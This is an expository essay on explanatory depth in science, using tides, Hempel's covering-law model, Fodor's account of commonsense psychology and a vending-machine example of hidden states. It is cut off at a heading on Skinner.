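# What makes a scientific theory deep: hidden states, counterfactual robustness and structure

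## What is being asked when a theory is called deep?

Philosophers of science call a theory deep when it explains why a system behaves as it does, and shallow when it does little more than summarise the behaviour. The distinction comes up in physics, psychology and research on the inner workings of neural networks, wherever a model predicts well and its users want to know whether it also explains. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, remarked that the large literature on explanation contained few systematic attempts to say what depth is. The tides are a useful first example, because people could predict them long before anyone could explain them.

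### Tide tables and gravitation

A ship's pilot who needs the height of the next high water looks it up in a table. NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?*, a guide from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, describes how the agency makes its predictions. It treats the water level at a port as a sum of 37 cosine curves, each with its own period. Leaving out some corrections for the year, the formula is

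h(t) = H₀ + Σ Aᵢ cos(aᵢt − φᵢ)

where h(t) is the height at time t, H₀ is the mean level and aᵢ is the speed at which curve i runs through its cycle. The speeds come from astronomy. The largest lunar curve, for example, peaks twice every 24 hours and 50 minutes, because a place on the rotating Earth needs that long to come round to the moon again. The amplitude Aᵢ and the lag φᵢ can come only from measurements at the port itself, at least thirty days of them and preferably a year or more. Parker (2007), in *Tidal Analysis and Prediction*, gives the reason: the size and timing of a local tide depend on how water moves through that particular ocean and bay.

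Gravitational theory starts from the moon. The moon pulls harder on the water facing it than on the Earth's centre, and the difference between the two pulls raises the tide. For a moon of mass M at distance d from an Earth of radius R, the difference for each unit of mass is

GM/(d − R)² − GM/d² ≈ 2GMR/d³

where G is the gravitational constant and the approximation holds because R is small beside d. On the far side of the Earth the pull is weaker than at the centre by nearly the same amount, so the water bulges there as well. A coast that turns with the Earth passes both bulges, which is why most coasts have two high tides in a lunar day. The cube of the distance also accounts for the modest part that the sun plays. NOAA puts the sun's attraction on the Earth at more than 177 times the moon's but its tide-raising force at only about half, since the sun is 390 times further away.

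The table is the better guide for a ship entering harbour. LibreTexts' *Tide Prediction* says that even the more elaborate dynamic theory of tides gives predictions too inaccurate for mariners, particularly in complicated estuaries and bays. But the formula also covers a moon at a different distance. If the moon were twice as far away, its tidal force would be one eighth as strong, since 2GMR/(2d)³ is one eighth of 2GMR/d³. Ocean Motion's *Tide-Generating Forces Background* states the same eightfold drop. The table can't be used for this case because its amplitudes record how the port responded to the moon at roughly its present distance. Its lunar periods would also be wrong, because a more distant moon would take longer to orbit.

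Both sides of this contrast need qualifying. The moon's distance varies a little over a month, and a good tide table includes the effect. In *Sequel to the Epoch of Newton*, Whewell describes how the mathematician John Lubbock used nineteen years of records from the London Docks to make tables for the effect of the moon's parallax, a measure of its distance. Such tables cover only the narrow range of distances the moon reaches. Beyond that range, a user could only extend the trend without knowing whether it would hold. The gravitational answer concerns the force, so anyone who wanted the new height at London Bridge would still have to work out how the Thames responds.

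### Describing, predicting and explaining

A list of past high waters describes the tide. A formula that compresses the list is a descriptive summary, a compact statement of how a system has behaved that makes no claim about what produces the behaviour. Prediction extends the summary to cases nobody has observed yet, and it works as long as whatever produced the old record stays in place. An explanation gives the reason something happens. The fact or pattern to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum, may be a single event, such as this morning's high water, or a regularity, such as the two high tides a day. The cosine formula has the two daily tides built into it but doesn't explain them, whereas the difference between the moon's pull on the near and far sides of the Earth does.

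A generalisation relates some properties of a system to others across many cases, and it can be true and useful without explaining anything. By about 100 BCE the Greek scholar Posidonius had found that the timing of the tides at Cadiz followed the moon, according to Woodworth (2023), in *Tidal science before and after Newton*. A table in a manuscript of the thirteenth-century monk John of Wallingford put high water at London Bridge 3 hours and 48 minutes after the moon's passage overhead at new and full moon, and added 48 minutes for each day after that. Neither man could explain why the tides followed the moon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the everyday example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species with complete accuracy and still explain nothing that a biologist wants explained.

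Depth is therefore different from truth. Galileo's theory of the tides had the form of a deep theory, but it was false and so did not explain the tides. He held that the Earth's daily rotation alternately adds to and subtracts from its motion round the sun, so that the ocean basins speed up and slow down and the water in them slops about like water in a barge. The theory described a mechanism and implied what would happen if the Earth did not rotate. But it also implied one high tide per solar day, whereas most coasts have two per lunar day.

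Accuracy is also separate from depth, as the pilot's preference for the table suggests. Hitchcock and Woodward find the same tension in economics, where the older institutional studies often described particular firms and markets more faithfully than the modern theory of industrial organisation, but explained less. They also separate depth from breadth. Joining Galileo's law of free fall with an "and" to the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas produces a law that covers more of the world than Galileo's does. But the joint law explains no more about why a stone took three seconds to fall, because the part about gases has no bearing on the stone.

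### Hempel's covering-law account

Modern discussion of these matters begins with the philosopher Carl Hempel, who set out his view with Paul Oppenheim in 1948 and developed it over the next two decades. On his account, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion is the thing to be explained. The premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them logically, and at least one premise must state a law of nature that the argument needs. This is called the covering-law model, because the law "covers" the case, or more technically the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek for law. One of Hempel's examples of a law is that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure. From this law and the fact that someone heated a sample of gas under constant pressure, it follows that the sample expanded. It may also be true that every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is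 bald, but this is an accident rather than a law, so it does not explain why any member is bald.

Hempel thought such an argument gives understanding because it shows that, given the circumstances and the laws, the event "was to be expected". On this view, explanation and prediction differ only in whether someone gives the argument before or after the event. The view is attractive because it says exactly what an explanation must contain and avoids the notion of a cause, which Hempel and other empiricists wanted to analyse rather than take for granted.

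*The Second Decade (1958-67)*, by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, reviews two counterexamples that became standard. In one, a flagpole of height h stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length s = h/tan θ. If the pole is ten metres high and the sun is at 30 degrees, the shadow is about 17.3 metres long, and the derivation explains its length. But the equation can be rearranged as h = s tan θ, so the pole's height can also be derived from the shadow, the angle and the same law. This second argument meets all of Hempel's conditions, yet hardly anyone would accept that the pole is ten metres high because its shadow is 17.3 metres long.

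The barometer example raises a different problem for Hempel's account. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever a working barometer's reading drops sharply. We can then derive tonight's storm from that law and a sharp drop this afternoon. The prediction is sound, but the drop does not explain the storm, because a change in the atmosphere caused both. Salmon adds the example of mariners before Newton. Given a strict correlation between the moon and the tides, they could have constructed an argument of Hempel's form for every high tide without explaining any of them.

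Requiring the premises to describe earlier facts than the conclusion would not have helped, because the barometer falls before the storm arrives. Hempel considered a condition of that sort and declined to add it. Salmon thinks the derivations fail because they leave out causes, since the pole causes the shadow and not the other way around. That seems right, but an empiricist like Hempel will ask what the word "causes" adds to the regularity.

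Hitchcock and Woodward's answer uses two further notions, counterfactuals and interventions. A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if things were different, such as the statement about a moon at twice its distance. An intervention is a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip leaves the pole as it was. Pushing the barometer's needle down with a finger doesn't bring a storm. Explanatory generalisations continue to hold under interventions on the quantities they mention, while a generalisation that only tracks two effects of a common cause breaks down. Hitchcock and Woodward keep the form of Hempel's argument, with particular facts and a generalisation as premises, but they require the generalisation to hold under interventions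 where he required it to be a law.

The change also makes room for generalisations with exceptions. Hempel's laws were essentially exceptionless, but few statements in biology, psychology or economics are. According to Mendel's law of segregation, each of the two forms of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sex cell. Biologists use the law constantly, although they know of genes that end up in more than half of the sex cells. Philosophers mark such statements with the phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". The tide table needs the same qualification, since a river in flood will reduce the range of the tide and make the prediction wrong.

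Even when a derivation does explain an outcome, Hempel's account gives no way to measure how deep the explanation is. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, compares three ways to derive the planets' positions on some date from their earlier positions. The first uses Newton's laws of motion, the second uses Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and the third uses a made-up "law" that whenever the planets are in exactly those earlier positions, they later reach exactly the positions to be derived. If all three count as laws, all three arguments make the outcome equally certain, yet Newton's seems deeper than Kepler's, and Kepler's deeper than the made-up one. If explaining an outcome only meant showing that it was to be expected, the three arguments would explain it equally well. Weslake suggests, on Hempel's behalf, counting how many possible phenomena each law could explain, but this measures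 breadth, and the law about stones and gases counts against it.

### Three requirements

Later authors have proposed several things that the ranking might measure, and three of them concern the content of a theory's generalisations. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor required these generalisations to be about unobservable states and to work together in a certain way to yield predictions. A theory posits unobservable states, and people know them only through their effects. Fodor had beliefs and desires in mind, but many of Newton's predecessors would have seen the moon's attraction as another, suspicious example. When Kepler proposed that the moon attracts the sea, Galileo dismissed the idea as mysticism.

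Hitchcock and Woodward develop the requirement of counterfactual robustness. They grade explanations by the range of changed circumstances in which a generalisation would still hold. The most precise form of this robustness is invariance, in which the generalisation continues to hold when interventions change its own variables.

To meet the demand for structural information, a theory must describe something about the system's parts, their organisation, or how its states produce one another. Philosophers of mechanism describe this structure as parts and activities organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. In *When Is a Theory Superficial?*, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2025) make a related demand when they contrast deep theories, which invoke underlying mechanisms, with superficial ones, which keep to readily observed facts.

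None of these authors proposed the three requirements as a list, and they were answering different questions. Fodor was defending the everyday psychology of belief and desire, Hitchcock and Woodward were giving a general theory of causal explanation, and Pober and Schwitzgebel were asking what makes a theory of belief superficial. It is therefore unsurprising that a theory can meet some of the requirements and not others.

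In the second century, Ptolemy attributed the tides to a power that the moon exerts on the waters. This power is hidden, but the attribution alone does not specify what a more distant moon would do or how the power works. Hitchcock and Woodward offer "The car accelerated because Mary pressed the pedal" as a shallow explanation. It holds up under intervention, since pressing or releasing the pedal does change the car's speed, but it mentions only things we can observe and leaves out the engine. A chart of an estuary gives useful structural information about the shape and depth of the basin, but without a theory of moving water, nobody can use the chart to work out how any change would affect the tide.

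Newton's own theory is harder to classify. It posits a hidden attraction, and it would still hold if the masses and distances of the bodies were very different. But it describes only part of the structure. It takes account of the arrangement of Earth, moon and sun but doesn't explain what carries the pull between them. Someone who thinks depth requires a complete mechanism must count this gap against the theory, even though Hitchcock and Woodward list it first among their examples of a deep explanation.

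## What did Fodor require of a deep theory?

Fodor discusses depth for only about a page, in the first chapter of *Psychosemantics*, which also appears in Bermúdez's anthology *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006). There he defends commonsense psychology, the everyday explanation of what people do by what they believe and want. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards something that a sentence can state, such as that it will rain. By the 1980s some philosophers doubted that such states exist. Before answering them in detail, Fodor wanted to show that commonsense psychology was worth saving, and its depth was one of his reasons.

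### The wording of the passage

Fodor thinks that everyday explanations of behaviour, when someone spells them out, often have the "deductive structure" of explanations in science. They seldom work by applying a proverb, such as that the burnt child fears the fire or that money can't buy happiness. He therefore thinks commonsense psychology is more than a stock of proverbs, which he agrees aren't worth saving. On page 7 of the book, he gives the deductive structure two parts. The generalisations are "defined over unobservables", so they relate states that nobody can directly observe, and they lead to predictions by "iterating and interacting rather than by being directly instantiated".

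Instantiating a generalisation means applying it to a single case, as when we infer from "all ravens are black" that a particular raven is black. Fodor doesn't define "iterating" and "interacting", but his example suggests that generalisations iterate when the conclusion from one serves as a premise for the next, and interact when a prediction needs several together.

Fodor offers these two parts as an account of deductive structure, though they are often reported as his conditions on depth. His "test of the depth of a theory" comes a paragraph later. A theory passes if many of its generalisations cover "interactions among unobservables", so the test combines hidden states and interaction. It can't require this of all the generalisations, because a theory whose generalisations never mentioned behaviour would predict nothing that anyone could check. Fodor's reason for the test is that the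 most powerful causal generalisations turn out to concern unobservable causes. He presents this as a fact about the world, so it isn't true by definition that a deep theory concerns unobservable causes.

Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, a dissertation on Fodor and two of his critics, finds the point "rather opaque" and tries to clarify it with examples from physics. Light leaves a mirror at the angle at which it arrives, but we can't use this law to predict where a particular beam will go unless we know where it came from. Whether an aircraft will bank or lose height depends on many forces at once, so a prediction has to combine them. On her reading, Fodor thinks a person's behaviour depends on many mental states in the same way.

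### Hermia's inference

Fodor's example comes from the third act of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Hermia falls asleep near her lover Lysander in a wood and wakes to find him gone. When she meets Demetrius, who also wants to marry her, she accuses him of murdering Lysander. Fodor reconstructs her reasoning roughly as follows.

| Hermia starts from | Generalisation | She concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Lysander has often told her that he loves her | People usually feel what they say they feel | Lysander loves her |
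| Lysander loves her | People wish those they love well | Lysander wishes her well |
| Lysander wishes her well, and there may be lions in the wood | People don't willingly leave someone they wish well in danger | Lysander did not leave willingly, so he has probably come to harm |
| Demetrius is Lysander's rival | Rivals in love don't wish each other well | Demetrius would not spare Lysander out of goodwill |
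| Demetrius wants to win Hermia and believes that he can't while Lysander lives | People try to bring about what they think they need in order to get what they want | Demetrius tried to kill Lysander |
| Demetrius tried to kill Lysander | People mostly succeed in what they try to do | Demetrius has perhaps killed Lysander |

Fodor states the generalisation about wanting and trying more exactly. If a person x wants P, believes that P won't happen unless Q does, and believes that x can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, x tries to bring about Q. For Demetrius, P is "Demetrius wins Hermia" and Q is "Lysander is dead". The generalisation therefore predicts that Demetrius will try to kill Lysander, and the generalisation about success predicts that he will probably succeed.

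Fodor says he has left out many intermediate steps, and some of them matter. The rule about trying applies only if Demetrius also believes he can kill Lysander, which Hermia has to assume. The reconstruction also doesn't rule out the lions.

The same rule can also fill in the step about Lysander, which Fodor covers in one sentence. Let P be "Hermia is safe" and Q be "Lysander stays with her". If Lysander wished her well, he would have tried to stay, and since people mostly succeed in what they try to do, he would still be there. His absence means either that he did not wish her well or that something stopped him, and Hermia rejects the first possibility because she trusts his declarations of love. The same two rules, about trying and about succeeding, lead her to expect Lysander to stay and Demetrius to kill, because she attributes different beliefs and desires to each man.

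The letters P and Q give the rule much of its power. It covers any person and anything they might want. But the same P has to appear in both the desire and the belief. If Demetrius wanted Hermia but believed only that Lysander's death would make him rich, the rule would not predict a murder.

We also can't predict what someone will do from a desire alone, without knowing how they believe they can satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes an experiment in which Heinz Wimmer and Joseph Perner showed children a puppet called Maxi, who hid his chocolate in a cupboard and went out. While he was away, his mother moved it to the refrigerator. When Maxi came back, the experimenters asked the children where he would look for it. Children up to about four typically chose the refrigerator, where the chocolate was, and children over five typically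 chose the cupboard, where Maxi believed it was. On the standard interpretation, the younger children know what Maxi wants but predict wrongly because they do not yet understand that a belief can be false.

Fodor concludes that Hermia must be relying on "an implicit decision theory". Decision theory is the mathematical study of how beliefs and desires together settle a choice, and a small calculation shows what interaction adds. Suppose that winning Hermia is worth 10 units to Demetrius, that killing a man costs him 4 in guilt and danger, and that he has no chance with her while Lysander lives. If he thinks that the murder would win her with probability p, his expected gain is

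10p − 4

which is positive when p is greater than 0.4. At p = 0.8 the gain is 4, and he has reason to kill. If he thinks that Hermia would probably hate him for it, so that p falls to 0.3, the gain is −1 and he holds back, although he wants her as much as before. If p stays at 0.8 but winning her is worth only 4, the gain is 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, and again he holds back. So no fixed amount of desire corresponds to murder.

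By contrast, inferring that Ann is angry because someone has insulted her takes a single application of one generalisation, that insults make people angry. Anger is a mental state and at least partly hidden, but the rule doesn't combine it with any other mental state. The rule therefore can't be used to predict what happens if Ann took the remark for a joke, or if she is furious but wants to keep her job. A belief-desire theory can take account of both cases because it includes what Ann thinks the speaker meant and what else she wants.

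Fodor's examples of shallow generalisations mention only what people can observe. One is the weather saying "red at night, sailor's delight", which people apply by looking at the sky. The other is the rule that people kill their rivals, which is false. He thinks the true generalisation is that people prefer their rivals to do badly, other things being equal. It does not mention behaviour, and it leads to a prediction only with further assumptions about how preferences affect actions.

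Hermia's conclusion is nevertheless wrong. A fairy has put a love potion on Lysander's eyes, and he has willingly left her for another woman. Her theory does not account for magical interference. Fodor thinks such exceptions no more count against commonsense psychology than a frozen river counts against the geologist's rule that meandering rivers erode their outer banks.

### Counterfactuals and structure

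Fodor states only one of the three general requirements on a deep theory, that its generalisations should concern unobservable states. His test doesn't mention counterfactual robustness, though he describes the generalisation Hermia relies on as "true and counterfactual-supporting". The generalisation implies that Demetrius would have had no such motive if he had believed that Hermia would never marry him. Fodor seems to expect any generalisation worth having to support counterfactuals. But he doesn't ask how large a change it must hold under, or whether a theory gets deeper as its generalisations hold under a wider range of changes. A theory could therefore pass his test as worded even if its generalisations about hidden states broke down after slight changes. Hitchcock and Woodward would count such a theory as shallow.

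The demand for structural information is also only implicit. A theory about interacting states is bound to describe how some of them produce others. In Hermia's theory, a desire and a belief together produce an attempt, but the theory doesn't describe the parts of the system that has these states. Someone could accept every generalisation in the table without knowing whether people think with the brain or the heart.

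Later in the chapter Fodor does propose a structure, which he calls the representational theory of mind. On this theory, believing that it will rain is having a symbol in one's head that means it will rain and that plays the part of a belief in one's thinking. A train of thought is a sequence of such symbols, each causing the next. Computers show how this could work. A computer changes symbols according to their form alone, but it can be designed so that true premises lead only to true conclusions. Fodor offers the theory as the science that might show commonsense psychology to be right, but he doesn't say that commonsense psychology needs it to be deep.

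Some philosophers thought that commonsense psychology is committed to a definite architecture of the mind, meaning a particular arrangement of its parts and processes. If it is, discoveries about the mind's architecture could refute it. Radu Bogdan, a philosopher who rejects the view that commonsense psychology is an early empirical theory, denies that it has any such commitment. Fodor's test supports Bogdan on this narrower point, because a theory can meet the test without specifying the mind's architecture.

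### Why commonsense psychology was worth saving

Fodor argues that commonsense psychology works, that it is deep and that people can't do without it. To show that it works, he imagines a stranger phoning him in New York from Arizona to invite him to lecture the following Tuesday. Fodor says he will be on the three o'clock flight. Several days later and thousands of miles away, he arrives and the stranger is there to meet him. The stranger inferred from Fodor's words that he intended to come, and expected him to act on that intention. Fodor adds that mechanics, the best science of middle-sized objects, is useless for predicting where his body will be next Thursday, and that it is far easier to ask him.

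The success of commonsense psychology is only indirect evidence that it is deep, since tide tables also work without being deep. Fodor argues that depth distinguishes commonsense psychology from a list of proverbs that happens to be useful. He suggests that weather lore does badly partly because it consists of one-step rules.

The claim that people can't do without commonsense psychology rests on the lack of any other vocabulary to replace it. Fodor asks for a way to classify his promise and his arrival, without psychological terms, so that events of the second kind reliably follow events of the first, and nobody has one. Classifying by sound fails because different utterances of the same word may have no acoustic property in common. Classifying by bodily movement also fails. A burnt child avoids the fire, but which movement counts as avoiding it depends on where the child and the fire are.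 Completed laws of physics would cover all these motions, but only as motions of particles, and would not include the category of a promise.

Fodor wrote in the preface that if commonsense psychology collapsed, it would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991), a critical review of the book, takes its title from this remark. To prevent such a collapse, Fodor looked for a respectable science that posits states with the properties that common sense gives to beliefs and desires.

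Fodor laid down three conditions for a psychology to endorse the attitudes, and they are easy to confuse with his remarks on depth. The psychology must posit states that are semantically evaluable, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of commonsense psychology. A state is semantically evaluable if the world can make it true or false, as with a belief, or fulfil or frustrate it, as with a desire. Hamlet's belief that his uncle killed his father is true because the uncle did kill him, and that same belief makes Hamlet treat his mother harshly. The third condition requires such states to behave more or less as people expect beliefs and desires to behave.

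These conditions identify one kind of theory, but the test of depth applies to any theory. Newton's theory of gravitation posits an unobservable attraction, but the attraction isn't true or false of anything, so it isn't a belief. A theory of the brain could likewise be deep without positing beliefs or desires. A psychology is less likely to meet all three conditions without being deep, because it would have to preserve most of the generalisations about beliefs and desires, and many of those describe how hidden states interact.

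Fodor admitted that he was stipulating the conditions. Jones and colleagues were not sure that they had any intuitions about the essential properties of the attitudes, but accepted the stipulation for the sake of argument. They also asked why beliefs should need a place in a science at all, since Picasso prints and comfortable chairs have none and nobody doubts that they exist. They answered on Fodor's behalf that beliefs matter because of what they explain, and that these explanations are false if no respectable science has a place for beliefs.

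### Deep theories that are false

A theory can pass Fodor's test and still be false, as the caloric theory of heat shows. Chemists in the late eighteenth century explained heat by caloric, an invisible fluid whose particles repel one another and are attracted to ordinary matter. To explain why an iron bar expands in a fire, they combined several claims about the fluid. Caloric flows from hotter bodies to colder ones, so it enters the bar, and the repulsion between its particles pushes the particles of iron apart. The theory posited something unobservable, and its predictions followed from several generalisations taken together. But there is no such fluid. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as the boring went on, which is hard to explain if heat is a substance that was in the metal to begin with.

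The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that commonsense psychology is false in the same radical way. He agreed with Fodor that it is a theory, with beliefs and desires as its theoretical states. But he thought that nothing in the head answers to these terms, a view called eliminative materialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a prominent argument for the view:

1. Beliefs and desires are the posits of folk psychology, another name for commonsense psychology.
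2. Folk psychology is false.
3. The posits of false theories do not exist.
4. Therefore beliefs and desires do not exist.

Part of the case for the second premise is that commonsense psychology leaves a great deal unexplained. Gall mentions sleepwalking and blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to objects they say they can't see. Critics also commonly call the theory sterile. As Fodor reports the complaint, commonsense psychology has barely progressed since Homer and not at all since Jane Austen.

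Fodor answers that common sense isn't a research programme, so its critics should look for progress in the science that tries to vindicate it. He finds a great deal of progress there, above all in computers, which show that a physical process can respect the meanings of symbols. He accepts that the theory has gaps, but a theory of why people act need not also explain sleepwalking, and neuroscience may explain what it leaves out. Fodor also expects many common-sense beliefs about the mind to be false, since his position requires only that enough of them be roughly true.

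The third premise looks too strong. People once explained a phlegmatic temperament by an excess of phlegm. That explanation is false, but as Jones and colleagues observe, some people are still phlegmatic. In the same way, there might be beliefs even if commonsense psychology fails. But Jones and colleagues think this would be little comfort to Fodor, who cares about beliefs because they explain what people do.

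Fodor's main argument against the second premise is that commonsense psychology predicts so well. This argument is weaker than he suggests, because the caloric theory also made successful predictions. The fact that nobody can do without commonsense psychology doesn't help either, since he concedes in a note that a theory might be "both indispensable and false". Depth, success and indispensability together give a good reason to look for a science of belief, and Fodor claims only that much for them at this stage. Whether beliefs and desires exist depends on what such a science finds.

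### Simulation

Churchland and Fodor both assumed that people use a theory to predict one another. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed that people do it by simulation. On this view, Hermia imagines having Demetrius's desires and beliefs, decides what to do in his place, and expects him to decide the same. She doesn't need to know any generalisation about how beliefs and desires lead to action, just as someone can test a key by trying it in the lock without knowing how locks work.

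If this is right, Hermia may have no theory for Fodor to call deep. Early simulationists used the same point against Churchland. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman argued that if people do not use a theory, the question of whether the things it posits exist does not arise.

Fodor's chapter doesn't reply to simulation, but he could use the following reply. Simulation gives the right answer only if the other person's mind works like one's own. Hermia's pretence would work only if desires and beliefs produced attempts in Demetrius in much the same way as they do in her. There must then be true generalisations about how these states interact, whether or not she knows them, and a psychologist could write them down. The theory in the table would be just as deep, although Fodor would be wrong to say that Hermia knows it. This reply keeps his claim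 about what a theory of belief and desire is like, but gives up his claim that everyone has one.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued in 1992 that mistakes could help to decide whether people predict others' choices by using a theory, as they believed, or by simulation. Someone who simulates another person runs that person's situation through her own decision-making, so she should reproduce the person's oddities, since she shares them. If people regularly fail to foresee an odd pattern of choice that they would show themselves, this suggests that they are relying on a mistaken theory. The argument works only if the simulator had the right inputs, because pretending to have the wrong beliefs would also produce mistakes.

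The philosopher Daniel Hutto has a simpler alternative to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who expects Betty to stop at a red light. John might reason that Betty wants to be safe, that she believes stopping is safest, and that people do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Or he might rely on the generalisation that most drivers stop at red lights. Hutto suspects that John relies on the generalisation, and that philosophers have exaggerated how often people think about beliefs and desires.

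Hutto may well be right about traffic. Much of social life is so regular that one-step rules are enough, and Fodor's stranger at the airport might have relied on the rule that speakers who accept an invitation turn up. But if Betty is rushing an injured child to hospital, the rule about drivers doesn't help John. He can revise his prediction by considering what she now wants and what she believes about the cross traffic. So even if Hutto is right that people use the deep theory less often, they may still have it for cases where the simple rules fail.

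### Theory or craft

A more radical objection is that commonsense psychology was never meant to be a theory, and is closer to a craft or a social practice. Gall discusses this contrast in a chapter on Daniel Dennett, who reviewed *Psychosemantics*. Drawing on criticisms by Dennett and Lynne Rudder Baker, she suggests that commonsense psychology is an explanatory practice that does not rest on a theory. Bogdan similarly calls it a practice of "coding, utilizing, and sharing information" about other members of one's species. People can excel at such a skill without any theory behind it, just as they can learn to throw a curveball without being able to say how the throw works.

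Gall argues that Fodor's generalisations add nothing to explanations of what people do. Suppose she explains being late by saying that heavy snow made the road dangerous. Fodor would add the generalisation that people take more care in dangerous conditions. She replies that this is part of what "dangerous conditions" means, so it explains nothing further. She says the same about the airport example. Saying sincerely that you will do something partly consists in being ready to do it, so no theory is needed to connect the words to the act. She thinks the generalisations are more like the rules that define chess than like laws of nature.

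The argument is persuasive for short, familiar exchanges, such as asking for a drink and getting one, but less so for Hermia's inference about Demetrius. The meanings of "rival" and "want" do not settle whether he has killed anyone, and most of the steps in her reasoning are only usually true. People sincerely announce intentions and then forget them or lose their nerve, which would be puzzling if intention and action were connected purely by meaning. A connection in meaning also does not rule out a causal one. The sun causes sunburn, even though a sunburn is by definition a burn from the sun.

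Gall also denies that mental states are unobservable. When her daughter's foot goes through a board on a dock and she hears the leg snap, she says she sees the pain and does not infer it. People can keep their beliefs and intentions to themselves, but she thinks this only shows that they are not displaying them. She may be right about pain and joy, but Fodor's example depends on something harder to see, Demetrius's belief that he can't win Hermia while Lysander lives. Hermia thinks Demetrius looks like a murderer, but she needs to attribute that belief to him to understand why he would have become one.

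If the craft view is correct, commonsense psychology doesn't need a science to vindicate it. Gall thinks people should judge it by how well it predicts and interprets what others do. The drawback is that Fodor's comparison with science becomes pointless, because a practice has no generalisations of its own that could be deep or shallow.

Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith have proposed an alternative that keeps something of both views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat commonsense psychology as a model, a set of hypothetical structures that people build from common elements such as beliefs, desires and actions. People can fill in the model differently for different purposes, and they need not know any psychological laws. The elements of the model still interact, much as Fodor wanted. But its users may take it either as a description of what causes behaviour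 or only as a device for prediction. Someone who takes it only as a device for prediction uses beliefs and desires as the pilot uses the cosine curves in a tide table, and has no explanation of why Demetrius did anything.

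## What do unobservable states add to a record of behaviour?

Someone who treats beliefs and desires only as tools for predicting behaviour should expect that other tools could predict it too. Behaviourist psychologists drew that conclusion and tried to connect what people do directly with what has happened to them. Their case is easier to assess for a vending machine than for a person, because a vending machine has few hidden states and a description of its behaviour fits on a page.

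### A machine that sells drinks

Fodor's *Scientific American* article *The Mind-Body Problem* (1981) describes a machine that sells a drink for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). An earlier drinks machine appears in Block's *What Is Functionalism?* (2007, first published in 1980), which refers readers to a 1975 paper by R. J. Nelson. Fodor's machine has two states, S1 and S2, and follows four rules.

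| State | Coin | The machine delivers | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | nickel | nothing | S2 |
| S1 | dime | a drink | S1 |
| S2 | nickel | a drink | S1 |
| S2 | dime | a drink and a nickel | S1 |

In effect, a machine in S2 has five cents of credit. Fodor compares this machine with a simpler one that takes only dimes and has a single state, S0. Being in S0 just means delivering a drink whenever a dime goes in, and a behaviourist can accept this definition because it mentions only the coin and the drink. S1 can't be defined this way, because its definition must also mention S2, the state a nickel moves the machine into. Fodor uses the contrast to explain functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states.

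A customer can't see which state the machine is in, but she can see that a nickel sometimes buys a drink and sometimes buys nothing. A record of the machine's observable behaviour therefore has to include the earlier coins. If the machine starts in S1, the record for three coins looks like this.

| Coins, in order | What the machine delivers for each |
|---|---|
| nickel, nickel, nickel | nothing; drink; nothing |
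| nickel, nickel, dime | nothing; drink; drink |
| nickel, dime, nickel | nothing; drink and nickel; nothing |
| nickel, dime, dime | nothing; drink and nickel; drink |
| dime, nickel, nickel | drink; nothing; drink |
| dime, nickel, dime | drink; nothing; drink and nickel |
| dime, dime, nickel | drink; drink; nothing |
| dime, dime, dime | drink; drink; drink |

Each further coin doubles the number of possible histories, so a table for n coins has 2ⁿ rows, which is 1,024 for ten coins and 1,048,576 for twenty. The four rules yield every row of every table. In the third row, for example, the first nickel takes the machine from S1 to S2, the dime buys a drink with a nickel in change and returns the machine to S1, and the last nickel buys nothing. Because the rules and the table agree on every row, no sequence of coins could show one to be right and the other wrong.

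The rules are much shorter than the table, but so is a summary that mentions only coins and drinks. In the table, a dime always clears the credit, and nickels alternate between buying nothing and buying a drink. The next nickel therefore buys a drink if an odd number of nickels has gone in since the last dime, or since the start if there has been no dime, and otherwise buys nothing. A similar clause covers the change from a dime. This summary is about as short as the four rules and applies to histories of any length, so the rules' brevity is weaker support for them than it seems.

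The four rules and the record give different predictions when someone changes the machine's state directly. Suppose the state is the position of a lever, left for S1 and right for S2. After two dimes, an engineer opens the back and pushes the lever to the right. The next customers put in a nickel, a nickel and a dime. According to the four rules, the machine will deliver a drink, then nothing, then a drink and a nickel. According to the table and the short summary, it will deliver nothing, then a drink, then a drink without change. The machine does what the rules predict, so the table and the summary are wrong about all three coins. Their predictions match those of the rules again after the dime.

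A defender of the record can add the engineer's pushes on the lever to the list of observable events. With two coins and two kinds of push, a table of every sequence of ten events has 4¹⁰ rows, a little over a million, and it predicts correctly. But the old record gave no reason to list pushes on this lever rather than knocks on the case, or to expect any particular result from a push. Once the engineer knows that the lever's position is the state, she can work out beforehand that a push to the right will affect later customers in the same way as inserting a nickel when the machine is in S1.

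The state is also easier to find out than the history. Someone who buys a used machine doesn't know which coins have gone into it, but can find out its state by inserting one nickel. If a drink comes out, the machine was in S2 and is now in S1, and from then on the owner can predict everything it does. A behaviourist might say the owner has really learned a fact about the machine's past, that an odd number of nickels had gone in since the last dime. But if someone had moved the lever, this belief could be false and the owner's predictions would still all come true.

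### Skinner's way stations

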